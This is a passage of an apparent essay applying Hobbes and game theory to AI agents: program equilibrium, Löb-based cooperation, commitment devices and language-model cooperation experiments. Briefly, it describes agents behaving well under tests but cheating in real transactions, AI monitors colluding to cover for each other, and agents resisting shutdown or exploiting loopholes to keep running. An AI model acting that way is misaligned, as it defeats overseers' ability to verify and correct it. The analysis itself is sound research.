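If people recognise a fellow cooperator 80% of the time and mistake a cheat for one 20% of the time, *p*/*q* is 4. When half the population are constrained maximisers, their average payoff is 1.3 and the cheats' is 1.2. When only a quarter are, the averages are 1.05 and 1.1. Cooperators break even at one third of the population. Below that they do worse than cheats, even though they judge character just as well, because they meet too few other cooperators to make up for their mistakes. If *p*/*q* is 2 or less, the disposition gives no advantage however common it is.

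A verifiable commitment reduces *q* to zero. A constrained maximiser then averages 1 + *rp* and a straightforward maximiser averages 1, so the constrained maximiser does better as long as there is anyone else to cooperate with.

Sugden, in *On David Gauthier's Theories of Coordination and Cooperation*, calls constrained maximisation a famous departure from conventional game theory. Gauthier's argument for it has a well-known weak point. It shows that having the disposition is beneficial, but once her partner has performed, a constrained maximiser faces the same choice between 2 and 3 as anyone else, and taking the 3 can no longer change what he does. Gauthier holds that if it is rational to adopt a disposition, it is also rational to act on it. But he doesn't explain how someone who always does what benefits her most could turn herself into someone who doesn't. Neither difficulty arises with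 a computer program. Its owner makes the choice before it runs, and the program then follows its code, even when this means passing up the 3.

### Programs that read each other

Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium in 2004, for games in which players submit programs that read each other before they move. For the prisoner's dilemma, he proposed a program that cooperates (performs) if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects (withholds) otherwise. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) call it CliqueBot in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*. If both players submit CliqueBot, each gets 2. If one player submits anything else, CliqueBot defects and that player gets at most 1. Neither has a reason to switch, so the pair is a program equilibrium. This assumes that each player runs the program it has shown, and guaranteeing that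 in practice would take something like attested hardware.

CliqueBot is too strict to be of much use. Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, points out that rewriting a program without changing its behaviour is enough to defeat CliqueBot. Even renaming a variable would do this. Two companies that had each written an honest agent would get nothing from each other unless they had agreed on every character of the code beforehand.

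A player needs to know how the other program will behave, which is much harder to find out. Glass recalls a 2013 tournament whose entrants received each other's code. Attempts to analyse it went so badly that the top three finishers ignored it and played at random. There is also a theoretical limit. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, note that by Rice's theorem, a result in the theory of computation, no procedure can verify the behaviour of every possible program. But a program can still cooperate with the opponents whose behaviour it can work out and defect against the rest.

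The name DupocBot, which Andrew Critch and colleagues introduced in 2022, stands for "Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation". The program searches every proof in a system of formal arithmetic, up to a fixed length of *k* symbols, for one showing that its opponent will cooperate with it. If it finds one, it cooperates. Otherwise, it defects.

DupocBot cooperates only after proving that the other program will too, so nobody can cheat it as long as the proof system proves only true statements. If the other program always defects, no such proof exists, and DupocBot defects. It does cooperate with a program that always cooperates, provided *k* is large enough for it to find the short proof that exists in that case.

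### Why two DupocBots cooperate

When DupocBot meets a copy of itself, both copies cooperate, provided that *k* is large enough. This result is less obvious because each copy cooperates only if it can prove that the other will, which depends on whether the other can prove the same about the first, and so on. No proof of limited length could contain an endless regress, so one might expect both searches to fail and both copies to defect. Let X be the statement "DupocBot cooperates with DupocBot".

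1. Suppose that a proof of X with at most *k* symbols exists. DupocBot goes through all proofs of that length, so it finds this one and cooperates. X is therefore true.
2. Step 1 uses nothing except the text of DupocBot, so the proof system can carry out the same reasoning. It can therefore prove the statement "if X has a proof of at most *k* symbols, then X is true".
3. According to Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, a system that can prove "if X is provable, then X is true" can also prove X.
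4. A proof of X therefore exists. Each copy finds it, and both cooperate.

Löb's theorem shows that a system can prove "if X is provable, then X is true" only for statements X that it can prove anyway. This is surprising because a reliable system might seem able to prove it for any statement. The argument uses a sentence that refers to itself. Let L be the sentence "if L is provable, then X is true", and suppose that L is provable. The system can check proofs, so it can also prove that L is provable, and combining this with L gives a proof of X. Therefore, if L is provable, X is provable too. The system can already prove that if X is provable, X is true, so it can prove that if L is provable, X is true. This is L itself, so the system has proved L, and hence X.

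A single finite proof covers both programs, so they don't take turns predicting each other and the regress disappears. Löb's theorem sets no limit on the length of proofs, but Critch proved a version in 2019 that does. Duclaux and colleagues have since checked that version by computer for a particular system of arithmetic, along with the result that two DupocBots cooperate. The pair is also a program equilibrium, since each player already gets 2 and can't get 3 out of DupocBot by switching programs.

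The outcome depends heavily on what a program does when its search finds nothing. CupodBot reverses the rule and cooperates unless it can prove that its opponent will defect. With a large enough *k*, two CupodBots defect against each other, even though CupodBot looks like the more trusting program. A proof that CupodBot defects against itself would make it defect, so by Löb's theorem such a proof exists.

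When DupocBot meets CupodBot, DupocBot defects and CupodBot cooperates, whatever the value of *k*. This was an open problem until Duclaux and colleagues solved it with a symmetry argument. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout DupocBot's text turns it into CupodBot. The proof system treats the two words alike, so the two programs must make opposite moves. DupocBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so it must be the one that defects. One program can therefore exploit another even when each seems to follow a fair rule for dealing with strangers.

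DupocBot may also defect against a program that cooperates with it. Duclaux and colleagues describe a program that defects if it can prove that its opponent is CupodBot and otherwise cooperates. It finds no such proof when it plays DupocBot, so it cooperates. To cooperate in return, DupocBot would need a proof, within its limit of *k* symbols, that the other program's equally long search fails. Whether such a short proof exists depends on an unsolved problem in logic.

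These searches are finite but far too long to run, so Duclaux and colleagues worked out what the programs do by proving theorems about them. In a working version, each agent would probably supply the proof along with its code, since checking a proof is much easier than finding one. The Airlock that Ciliberto and colleagues designed already requires agents to supply proofs, but only for single actions.

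### The commitment folk theorem

Programs of this kind can sustain other outcomes besides mutual cooperation. Adam Kalai, Ehud Kalai, Ehud Lehrer and Dov Samet established the general result in *A Commitment Folk Theorem* (2010). As Lin and colleagues state it, players who can make their commitments depend on each other's code can sustain, in a single meeting, any payoffs that are feasible and individually rational. Payoffs are feasible if some combination of actions produces them on average, and individually rational if no player gets less than he could secure whatever the other did. In the first performer's game, that minimum is 1.

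The players agree on a plan, and each submits a program that carries out its part if the other has submitted the matching program and withholds otherwise. Anyone who departs from the plan gets at most 1, so any plan that gives both players more than 1 is stable.

Peace between equals is such a plan, but so are many worse ones. Suppose the first party always performs and the second performs only 60% of the time. The first averages 1.2 and the second 2.4. This is stable because the first party would fall to 1 by submitting another program. The reverse arrangement, which favours the first party, is also stable. So is mutual withholding, because a player can do no better than withhold against an opponent who always withholds. Schaefer and Sohn complain that endlessly repeated games have too many stable outcomes to allow any prediction, and the same complaint applies to this one-round game. Conditional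 commitments make peace possible, but the parties still have to bargain over which stable plan to adopt.

Duclaux and colleagues show the problem on a small scale. They calculated which combinations of eight programs, including DupocBot, CupodBot and programs that always cooperate or always defect, are stable in a prisoner's dilemma where mutual cooperation has a payoff of 2 and mutual defection a payoff of 0. They found 21 basic equilibria in three groups. Everybody cooperates in one group and everybody defects in another. The third group is a single equilibrium with cooperation 11 times out of 18 and an average payoff of 1.5.

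They then simulated populations in which programs that earn more become more common. Mutual defection was still stable, but every random starting mixture reached full cooperation. When the researchers added two more programs to the original eight, 97.5% of populations did. DupocBot seems to sustain cooperation, since it appears in every fully cooperative equilibrium with a probability of at least one ninth. Defectors can invade a population of unconditional cooperators, but none of the eight programs earns more against a population of DupocBots than DupocBot does.

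This makes the folk theorem's catch less worrying, at least for agents that copy whatever has worked for others. It doesn't help much in Hobbes's situation, because his people meet once, with their lives at stake, and selection has had no time to remove the bad plans.

### When agents see only part of each other

Real agents would rarely see all of one another's code. A company might let outsiders test its agent without showing them how it works, or outsiders might know only which family of models the agent belongs to. Duclaux and colleagues extended the theory to cases like these, where each program receives probabilities for which program it is facing.

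They prove that partial information is useless if each player can always find a replacement program that looks identical to the other side but makes whatever move the player likes. The stable outcomes are then exactly those of the original game without inspection, which in a prisoner's dilemma means mutual defection. They give black-box testing as an example. An agent that can tell a test from a real transaction can behave well in every test and still cheat in the transaction, so passing the tests does not commit it to behaving well in the transaction.

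They found a sharp threshold between no information and full information. Transparency ran from 0, where programs receive no information about their opponent, to 1, where they are told exactly which program it is. The experiment also varied how cautious the programs were. A program with a caution of 0.8 cooperates only if its opponent is at least 80% likely to be a program it would cooperate with under full transparency. At this caution level, with signals based on how programs behave, every equilibrium at a transparency of 0.47 was mutual defection. At 0.48, full cooperation became stable, and every simulated population reached it.

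Less cautious programs needed less information. With a caution of 0.5, the threshold was 0.14 for signals based on behaviour and 0.07 for signals based on code similarity. Programs that insisted on certainty cooperated only under full transparency. These numbers come from eight toy programs, and the single threshold depends on the convention adopted for pairings whose outcomes are not yet logically settled. Under the opposite convention, high transparency still leads to full cooperation, but without a single threshold. Both this model and Gauthier's imply that inspection doesn't have to be perfect, but achieves nothing below some level of reliability.

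The researchers regard this mostly as a danger. They have in mind AI systems that developers use to check on one another. The transparency that lets two agents keep a peace also lets these systems cooperate in covering up for each other.

### What language models do with these devices

The agents now coming into use are language models, and we can infer little about their behaviour from a theorem about proof-searching programs. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the first broad comparison of devices that should make cooperation worthwhile. They tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, and told each to maximise its own points. The models played four games in which a player who cooperates gives up some points and the others gain more. One was a prisoner's dilemma with exactly the payoffs that Hobbes's first performer faces. The researchers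 ran every combination of models three times, which produced more than 50,000 decisions.

With no device in place, the newer models nearly always defected, whether or not they reasoned before answering. Only the oldest, GPT-4o, cooperated about half the time in most of the games. The researchers then tried four kinds of device:

- With repetition, the same players met again after each round with a probability of 80% and saw the last three rounds.
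- With reputation, players changed partners every round and saw the new partner's record. In a fuller version they also saw the records of that partner's earlier partners.
- With mediation, players could hand their move to a mediator that followed a published plan.
- With contracts, players could agree on payments between them that depended on what each one did.

For the last two, each model first proposed a mediator or a contract. The players voted on the proposals, and each then decided whether to use the winning one.

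The table shows what share of the possible gain from cooperation the players achieved. At 0% everyone defects and at 100% everyone cooperates. The right-hand column shows the result of a simulation in which models that earn more become more common.

| Device | All six models equally common | After successful models spread |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 32% | not calculated |
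| Reputation, fuller record | 23% | not calculated |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

The low scores for reputation count against Hobbes's reply to the Foole, which relies on people refusing to deal with known cheats. The models shunned partners who had defected in the previous round, but they also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record. Giving the models more information about the past made the results slightly worse.

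Contracts and mediation did well because they make the right move easy to see. If a contract makes anyone who withholds pay *x* to a partner who performed, cheating yields 3 − *x* instead of 3, and performing for a cheat yields *x* instead of 0. When *x* is more than 1, performing is the better move whatever the other side does. A mediator can achieve much the same by performing for both players if both delegate and withholding for a player who delegates alone. Delegating is then never worse than acting for oneself, and it yields 2 instead of at most 1 if the other player also delegates.

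The models were fairly good at inventing such terms. In the prisoner's dilemma, 81% of the contracts they proposed made cooperation at least as good as defection in every case and sometimes better. One good proposal was usually enough, because the others voted for it. They mostly cited their own payoffs as reasons, so they weren't cooperating out of kindness. The weaker models, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, often failed to delegate even to a mediator that would have benefited them. More capable models have since replaced all six.

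With contracts and mediators like these, agents don't have to understand one another. In an open-source game they have to read each other's code, and Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested how well language models can do this. They collected 239 programs that people had written for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and asked models whether each one would cooperate for ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right 88% of the time after the researchers removed comments and revealing class names. Replacing every name in the code with a meaningless string lowered this only to 84%.

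To see roughly what 88% accuracy implies, suppose that agents misjudge one another 12% of the time in either direction. Two constrained maximisers would then recognise each other about 77% of the time, and a cheat would fool one of them 12% of the time. This makes *p*/*q* about 6.5, so Gauthier's disposition would be advantageous once about 18% of the population had it. The estimate is probably too optimistic, because nobody had written these programs to mislead a reader.

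Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other over ten rounds of revision. They told some agents simply to maximise their payoff, some to do so without deceiving anyone, and some to deceive where it helped. The deceptive agents tried more tricks but didn't do much better than their opponents, and they took only a moderate amount from the honest agents. In simulations where successful types spread, honesty and deception were both stable in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, but plain payoff maximisers took over in a more complicated coin-collecting game.

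This is limited evidence for commitment. The programs inspected their opponent's code most in the first round and much less after that. In the prisoner's dilemma they settled into simple rules like tit-for-tat, in which a player copies its opponent's last move. People reciprocate in this way without reading each other's code.

Glass replaced the code with plain English. In his game, each strategy is a short document that all the players can read. One player has 60 units and either splits them equally with the other or keeps everything. The choice may depend on the other player's document, so a language model, Claude Opus 4.6, reads both documents and determines which choice the first player's document implies. Each of the nine strategies played both roles against every strategy, including itself. "Mirror", which shares with those who would share with it, came first with 59.1 points. "Generous",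 which always shares, came eighth with 48.1, and "Selfish", which never shares, came last with 40.4.

The payoffs favour this result. Glass assumes that each extra unit matters less the more a player already has, so one share received makes up for about five shares given. In the first performer's game the ratio is only two to one. Universal selfishness is stable here too, because nobody gains by changing when every other player is Selfish.

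The cooperators came into conflict even though all of them could read each other perfectly and none could break its commitments. A strategy called "Cooperation coalition" takes everything from Generous because Generous subsidises cheats. "Chivalry" takes everything from anyone who would rob Generous. Each therefore punishes the other for following its own rule. Under strong selection, about 80% of starting populations ended with the coalition's rule in force and Generous extinct. In the other 20%, Generous survived under Chivalry's protection.

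### Who carries out the commitments

In CoopEval, the experimenters' software ran the games, moved the points under each contract, and made the moves for players who had delegated. A model could turn a contract down, but after accepting it could not avoid paying. In the worked example, the payment *x* has to be more than 1, the same condition that applies to the sovereign's fine in the first performer's game. The contract differs from the fine only in who receives the money, and somebody still has to collect it. The scores of 70% and 80% therefore measure what agents achieve when something enforces their commitments, and are no evidence that agents could have such commitments without an enforcer.

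The judge in Glass's game has even more power, because it reads the players' documents and makes their moves for them. When two strategies each share only if the other would, mutual sharing and mutual taking are equally consistent with the documents. The judge tends to choose sharing, which Glass describes as a feature of the arena and not of the strategies. For a pair of DupocBots, Löb's theorem determines the outcome without a judge. But they still need something to run their programs exactly as written, as Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner's software did for Kimi K2.

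Repetition came closest to working without an enforcer. Tewolde and colleagues point out that it requires no binding commitments, and they find it impressive that cooperation still reached 99% once successful models had spread. But the software guaranteed that players would survive each round and see an accurate record of what had happened. Hobbes's first performer, whose partner may kill him, has neither guarantee.

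## Whether binding promises remove the fear of attack

Refusing to make agreements protects a person from being cheated, but not from being attacked. If Hobbesian war comes from the fear of attack, agents that always keep their covenants might still fight, because a covenant restrains only those who made it, and only in the matters it covers.

Eggers (2011), in *Hobbes and game theory revisited*, argues that *Leviathan* derives the war from competition for goods and the need to strike first, not from broken covenants. Eggers thinks commentators have worried too much about whether keeping covenants is rational in the state of nature, because people who all fear one another will make few covenants. On this reading, broken promises are a symptom of the war, and preventing them would not necessarily end it.

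### Why peaceable people strike first

Hobbes says that someone who plants, sows or builds a comfortable home can expect others to join forces and take his crop, and perhaps his life or liberty too. Whoever takes the farm is then in the same danger from the next invader. Hobbes therefore thinks anticipation, or striking first for safety, is reasonable. To readers who doubt that people are so distrustful, he points out that they lock their doors at night and their chests against their own servants and children, even though they live under laws and armed officers.

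Gregory Kavka called the two kinds of people in this argument "moderates" and "dominators". Moderates want only what they need to survive, while dominators also enjoy conquest. Eggers and Schaefer and Sohn both point out that Hobbes justifies striking first before he mentions the dominators, whom he brings in with the word "also". Dominators make the fear of attack worse, but it would exist without them.

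Kavka doubted that striking first is always the safest policy. According to Moehler (2009), *Why Hobbes' State of Nature is Best Modeled by an Assurance Game*, Kavka argued that an attacker exposes herself to her victims' defence and marks herself as the person everyone else should eliminate first. This is a good objection where others can see who attacked, but it has less force against an attack that succeeds at once and leaves no witnesses.

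In chapter 14 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes applies his rule about new and reasonable fears to peace agreements. A weak prince who makes a disadvantageous peace with a stronger one must keep it unless a new and just cause of fear arises. A new fort on the border might be such a cause. The prince himself decides whether it is, because people in the state of nature are "judges of the justnesse of their own fears".

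A verifiable commitment would give the prince better evidence. If he could see that his neighbour could not attack him, the fort would no longer alarm him. He would still have to judge whether the check was reliable and whether it covered the kind of attack he feared.

### How fear spreads

Moehler represents the state of nature as an assurance game, in which each side prefers to hold back from attacking if the other will. In his version, each side gets 4 if both hold back and 0 if both attack. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 3 and the other gets −2. The only reason to attack is therefore doubt about whether the other side will hold back. A side should hold back if it thinks the other is at least two-thirds likely to do so.

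Schaefer and Sohn agree with Moehler that trust is the central problem, but they note that universal peace is also a stable outcome of his game, so the game cannot show that war is inevitable. It also leaves out the dominators. Hun Chung includes them in *Hobbes's State of Nature* (2015), which uses Bayesian game theory, where players assign probabilities to the kinds of people they may face. Chung shows that universal conflict can break out even when most people would strictly prefer peace. As Schaefer and Sohn summarise the model, this happens if there are enough dominators or if people value their own lives highly enough. They object that Hobbes doesn't treat life as infinitely valuable, since he says elsewhere that great pain can lead people to count death among the goods. If the value of life is finite, war requires some definite share of dominators.

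In *The Hobbesian Trap*, Baliga and Sjöström (2011) explain how a small number of dominators can frighten everyone else into attacking. Two leaders each decide whether to attack, and each knows only his own cost of attacking. Suppose each leader's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10, a leader who attacks a peaceful neighbour gains 1, and a leader who holds back while the other attacks loses 12.

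1. Leaders whose cost is below 1 attack whatever the other does. They are 10% of the population.
2. Leaders with slightly higher costs would prefer peace. But given a 10% chance of meeting an attacker, those with a cost below 2.1 do better to attack. This raises the share of attackers to 21%.
3. A 21% risk is enough to make leaders with costs up to 3.3 attack, and the share rises to 33%. It goes on to 46%, 61%, 77%, 95% and finally 100%.

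The leaders reason through all this before anyone acts. If the loss is 6 instead of 12, leaders with a cost above 6 never attack, and the spiral stops when attackers make up 20% of the population.

Baliga and Sjöström find that words alone can sometimes stop the spiral. Before acting, each leader calls himself a hawk or a dove. Fairly tough leaders, who want peace but are easily provoked, call themselves hawks because they care most about knowing what to expect. Two self-declared hawks leave each other alone, while a self-declared hawk and a self-declared dove fight. Very tough leaders and peaceable leaders all call themselves doves. If very tough leaders are rare enough, peaceable leaders can trust anyone who claims to be a dove, and peace becomes almost certain. Hobbes's view that words are too weak to restrain people is therefore too sweeping, although the result fails where very tough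 leaders are common.

Schaefer and Sohn's own model produces war without any dominators. It uses the first performer's payoffs of 2, 3, 1 and 0, but treats them as quantities of goods and assumes that people dislike unequal shares to different degrees. Someone who dislikes inequality enough would rather have 2 each than take 3 and leave the other with nothing. In one example, a sixth of the population dislike it too little to make that choice and always defect, so at most 83% can cooperate. People with a moderate dislike of inequality cooperate only if the chance that the other person will cooperate is higher than that, so they defect too, which leaves 62.5%. Even the most trusting people need a chance of two thirds, so nobody cooperates.

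If people in this example could see one another's preferences, any two who both preferred equal shares could keep the peace, which would cover 69% of all pairs. Nothing changes except what people know, and no sovereign threatens anyone, so the model supports the idea that verification could replace force. But it assumes that people see one another's preferences perfectly.

### How accurate a check has to be

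An example shows how much accuracy the fear of death requires. Suppose each party gets 4 if both hold back and 1 if both attack. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 3 and the other party gets 0.

If the other party holds back with probability *p*, restraint is worth 4*p* on average and attacking is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*. Restraint is at least as good when *p* is at least 1/2. That condition is easy to meet, but it assumes that being attacked is a minor loss. If the attack is likely to be fatal, −100 may be a better payoff to use than 0. Restraint is then worth 4*p* − 100(1 − *p*), and the threshold rises to 101/102, or about 99%.

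Now suppose that 20% of agents are dominators, who always attack if they can. Agents check one another before deciding what to do. Every peaceful agent passes, but so do 10% of the dominators, by mistake. Of 1,000 agents, 800 peaceful ones and 20 dominators pass, so the probability that an agent that passed is peaceful is 800/820, or about 97.6%. This is too low for restraint to be rational, because even if all the other peaceful agents held back, a peaceful agent would average about 1.5 by doing the same and about 3 by attacking. The peaceful agents therefore attack one another and get 1 each, although nearly all the agents that passed wanted peace. Restraint is rational only if fewer than 8 of the 200 dominators pass, a false-pass rate below about 4%.

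The table gives the highest false-pass rate that still makes restraint rational.

| Payoff to a restrained victim | Required chance that the other holds back | 5% dominators | 20% dominators | 50% dominators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | no check needed | no check needed | no check needed |
| −10 | 91.7% | no check needed | 36% | 9% |
| −100 | 99.0% | 19% | 4% | 1% |
| −1,000 | 99.9% | 1.9% | 0.4% | 0.1% |

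The best model that Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner tested judged 88% of programs correctly. If agents misjudged each other 12% of the time, whether the other was safe or dangerous, an agent that passed the check in the main example would have a 96.7% chance of being safe. That accuracy was good enough for Gauthier's constrained maximisers, who risked a single point, but it is too low when a mistake may be fatal.

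Combining two independent checks that each pass 10% of dominators would let only 1% through, which is well within the limit. But independent checks are hard to make, because a dominator that has designed its code to fool one inspector will probably fool a similar one too.

### What a refusal reveals

An optimist can answer that nobody needs to force agents to undergo checks. Peaceful agents gain the most from passing, so they will volunteer, and others will suspect those that don't. If 20% of agents are dominators, and 95% of peaceful agents volunteer but no dominators do, an agent that refuses has an 83% chance of being a dominator. This gives the remaining peaceful agents a strong reason to volunteer too, until refusing reveals an agent to be a dominator.

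Baliga and Sjöström describe a case where this works perfectly. A small country may have succeeded in building weapons, and inspectors never make mistakes. Its powerful neighbour attacks only out of fear, so an unarmed country is safe once it proves it is unarmed. An unarmed country therefore lets the inspectors in, and the neighbour can infer that a country that keeps them out is armed.

However, informative refusals do not make a pass more reliable evidence of safety. If failing a check is no worse than refusing it, every dominator may as well take it and hope to pass by mistake, and an agent that passes in the worked example is still only 97.6% likely to be safe. Dominators would refuse the check only if failing carried a penalty, which somebody would have to impose.

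A greedy neighbour, unlike a fearful one, attacks if the country is unarmed. Suppose a greedy neighbour attacks when it thinks the chance that the country has weapons is below 40%, and a fearful one attacks when it thinks the chance is above 60%. A country that doesn't know which it faces can start a weapons programme with an even chance of success and keep the result secret. Neither kind of neighbour then attacks. Under compulsory inspection, the greedy neighbour attacks if the programme has failed, and the fearful one if it has succeeded. Baliga and Sjöström conclude that removing ambiguity can be bad for peace.

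Inspecting an AI agent to learn what it will do may also reveal how to attack it. The remedy is to reveal the restriction on the agent and keep its defences hidden. A system built by Jin, Duan and colleagues already does something similar on a small scale, by proving that a safety filter is running while keeping the rest of the agent secret.

If ignorance causes war, preventing it may require much less than a sovereign. Chung draws this kind of conclusion about John Locke, who, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, preferred the state of nature to an absolute ruler's arbitrary power. In *Locke's state of nature and its epistemic deficit*, Chung traces war mainly to disagreements about probabilities and uncertainty about other people's motives. He suggests an "ultra-ultra-minimal state" that only solves these problems of knowledge. For AI agents, such a state might be little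 more than a trusted inspector, but an inspector can certify only the restrictions that agents have accepted.

### Attacks that commitments leave open

Hobbes expects attackers to use "force, or wiles", and a list of forbidden actions is unlikely to cover every wile. An agent that has bound itself not to delete a rival's files could still buy up the computing capacity the rival needs, or persuade a third agent to delete them. The Airlock that Ciliberto and colleagues designed avoids part of this problem by blocking every action that the agent cannot prove is within its contract. But the Airlock has no control over what happens outside it, and somebody has to write a contract that rules out the right things.

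Incomplete commitments can still be useful if they cover the deadliest attacks. Suppose they reduce the worst outcome in the worked example from −100 to −10. With 20% dominators, the acceptable false-pass rate then rises from 4% to 36%, which is much easier to achieve.

Another cause of war is a change in who is stronger. In "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995), the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight when war destroys things they could have shared. One of his answers is that a state in decline may attack while it still can. Suppose countries A and B dispute a territory worth 100, and each would lose 10 by fighting. This year A has a 70% chance of winning, so war is worth 60 to A and 20 to B. Both would prefer a division that gives A between 60 and 80 to war. But next year the odds will be reversed, and B will be able to demand at least 60, which leaves A with 40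 or less. A therefore attacks now, even though nobody has broken a promise and both sides know all the facts.

A verifiable commitment is the right remedy for this. If B binds itself now to leave A with 70, A gets 70 instead of 60 and B gets 30 instead of 20. Robert Powell's "War as a Commitment Problem" (2006) extends the idea to disputes over things that cannot be divided. The parties could draw lots, with each side's odds matching its chance of winning a war, and avoid the war's losses, provided the loser was sure to accept the result. This partly answers Eggers, who argues that Hobbes's people often compete for goods they cannot share, so no cooperative outcome is available. Binding commitments would make a lottery possible, though if both parties need the thing to survive, each would in effect be promising to die if it lost.

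The commitment must also survive the change in power that made it necessary. AI agents often become stronger because a developer replaces one model with another, and a restriction on the old model doesn't carry over to the new one unless the developer is also bound. Agents would also have to foresee the change, or at least write terms broad enough to cover it.

Parties that never join remain dangerous, and members may need joint force against them. Outsiders can also make members afraid of one another, because if A arms itself against an outsider, B sees the weapons too. In another of Baliga and Sjöström's models, a third party who wants war makes a public announcement and does nothing else. Everyone knows he wants war, yet a hostile announcement still makes both leaders more likely to attack, because each expects the other to react. His silence is also alarming, since it may mean that one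 leader is already so aggressive that he needs no encouragement. Neither leader can safely ignore the third party alone, but both could if they had verifiably bound themselves not to attack each other.

### Giving up the right of self-defence

Hobbes argues in chapter 14 that a covenant not to defend oneself against force is always void. People give up rights to gain some good for themselves, and letting oneself be killed brings none. The purpose of giving up rights is to protect one's life, so a man whose words seem to surrender it must have misunderstood them. The rule extends to wounds and imprisonment, partly because a man under attack cannot tell whether his attackers mean to kill him. People also choose the lesser evil by nature, and the danger of death in resisting is a lesser evil than certain death in not resisting. For this reason, condemned criminals are led to execution under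 armed guard, even though they consented to the law.

A party to an agreement not to attack can still defend itself, but chapter 13 of Leviathan treats striking first as a form of self-defence. If the right of self-defence, which Hobbes says no one can give up, covers dangers that a person only foresees, then he cannot fully give up striking first, and his promise not to do so is least reliable when he is most afraid. An agent that could bind itself to hold back even then could make a promise that Hobbes's people cannot.

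Some of Hobbes's reasons do not apply to machines. He argues that people naturally choose the lesser evil, but a program can follow an instruction to shut down without preferring to keep running. His argument that nobody gains by accepting death assumes that the agent's own survival is what matters. An agent that works for a company might serve the company better by accepting a rule that terminates the agent in certain circumstances, if other agents would otherwise refuse to deal with it. Such a covenant could be possible and sensible.

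The rule may still apply for other reasons. An agent usually has to keep running to complete a long task, so it has a reason to protect itself, and to use any loophole in its commitment, even if nobody designed it to value survival. It also remains uncertain about attackers' intentions, since it cannot be sure that inspectors it agrees to let in won't steal its passwords. Even if the rule does not hold for the machine, it probably holds for the machine's owner, who is human. If he fears for his life, he may switch off the restrained agent and start an unrestrained one, and on Hobbes's view no covenant he makes could prevent this.

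An unconditional promise never to resist would be foolish while some agents remained unbound. Agents could instead make a conditional commitment not to attack other bound agents, but stay free to resist anyone who attacked them.

### Sovereigns and agents that are hard to destroy

Hobbes describes one state of nature that people can live with, the one between kings. Kings have no power above them, and they stand like gladiators, with guns on their frontiers and spies among their neighbours. But he says this does not cause the misery of a war between individuals, because the kings protect their subjects' industry. Hoekstra (2007), in *Hobbes on the Natural Condition of Mankind*, points out that people need not try to escape this condition between sovereigns, since setting up sovereigns is the solution Hobbes recommends. If AI agents are more like kings than like private individuals, they might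 manage without a common power even if some fear remained.

A weak man can kill a strong one in his sleep, but a kingdom is harder to destroy, and so is an agent with copies on a dozen servers. If a restrained agent loses only 1 point when attacked, instead of 100, the required probability in the worked example falls from 99% to 67%. With 20% dominators, the peaceful agents could then hold back without any checks. Hoekstra's account of why trust does not develop in Hobbes's state of nature supports this. People can build trust through repeated dealings if the first ones carry little risk, but in Hobbes's world the first meeting may be fatal. Agents that could survive a betrayal could risk trying to cooperate.

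Having copies makes a machine harder to destroy, but identical copies share the same weaknesses, so one method of attack may destroy them all. An attacker with copies also has less to fear from retaliation, which weakens Kavka's argument against striking first. If the cost of attacking in Baliga and Sjöström's model ranged from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 10, half the population would attack regardless of what the other side did.

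The reason Hobbes gives for the lesser misery among kings is that they protect their subjects, not that they are durable. AI agents have owners and users instead of subjects, and these people could lose their savings or records even in a conflict that destroyed no agents.

Assurances between sovereigns have also failed to remove the fear of attack. Baliga and Sjöström discuss the outbreak of the First World War, when Germany's plans required it to defeat France within six weeks, before Russia could fully mobilise. Russia's mobilisation therefore led Germany to attack France, even though Russia had assured Germany that the mobilisation was not directed against it. A commitment Germany could verify might have made those assurances credible, but only if it had covered everything a mobilised army could do.

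Baliga and Sjöström also show that a leader's aggression depends on whom the leader answers to. In their model, the most warlike leaders are those who lose power only if they hold back and the other side attacks. Dictators, who keep power either way, are less aggressive. An AI agent would have the same incentive as the most warlike leaders if its owner replaced it whenever a rival took advantage of it but never for being too aggressive. Making agents hard to destroy would not remove that incentive.

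Experiments could test how much of this fear binding promises remove. In CoopEval, by Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, players could lose points but could not eliminate one another. A better test would let an agent strike first and remove its victim permanently. Researchers would hide which agents were dominators, let those agents design their code to pass the checks, and vary the false-pass rate. If the models are right, restraint should collapse once that rate passes a threshold that depends on how much harm an attack would do. A second version could add a form of attack that the agents' contracts do not mention. If agents then struck first although nobody had broken a contract, and stopped once a contract covered the new attack, their fear would have come from the gap in the contracts. If they kept striking first after the gap was closed, better promises would not be enough to remove the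 fear.

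## Whether binding promises restrain pride and the wish to dominate

Duellists usually keep their agreement to meet at a set place and hour with set weapons, even though one of them may die. Enforcing the agreement more strictly would only make the fight more certain. Hobbes says most duels come from rash words and the fear of dishonour, and will continue until people honour the man who refuses and disgrace the challenger. If pride causes wars in the same way, agents could keep every promise and still fight over their standing.

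### Glory, vainglory and signs of contempt

In chapter 6 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes defines glorying as "joy arising from imagination of a man's own power and ability". If the man judges his power by what he has done, Hobbes calls the feeling confidence. If he relies on flattery, or supposes himself powerful because the thought is pleasant, Hobbes calls it vainglory. Young men pick up vainglory from stories about heroes, and age and employment often cure them of it.

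Vainglory does not always make people dangerous. In chapter 11, Hobbes describes men who enjoy imagining themselves gallant but do not really believe in their ability. They boast and stay out of trouble. The men who rush into fights have been misled by flatterers or by one lucky success. Even they retreat from danger if they can, because they would rather risk their honour, which an excuse can restore, than their lives.

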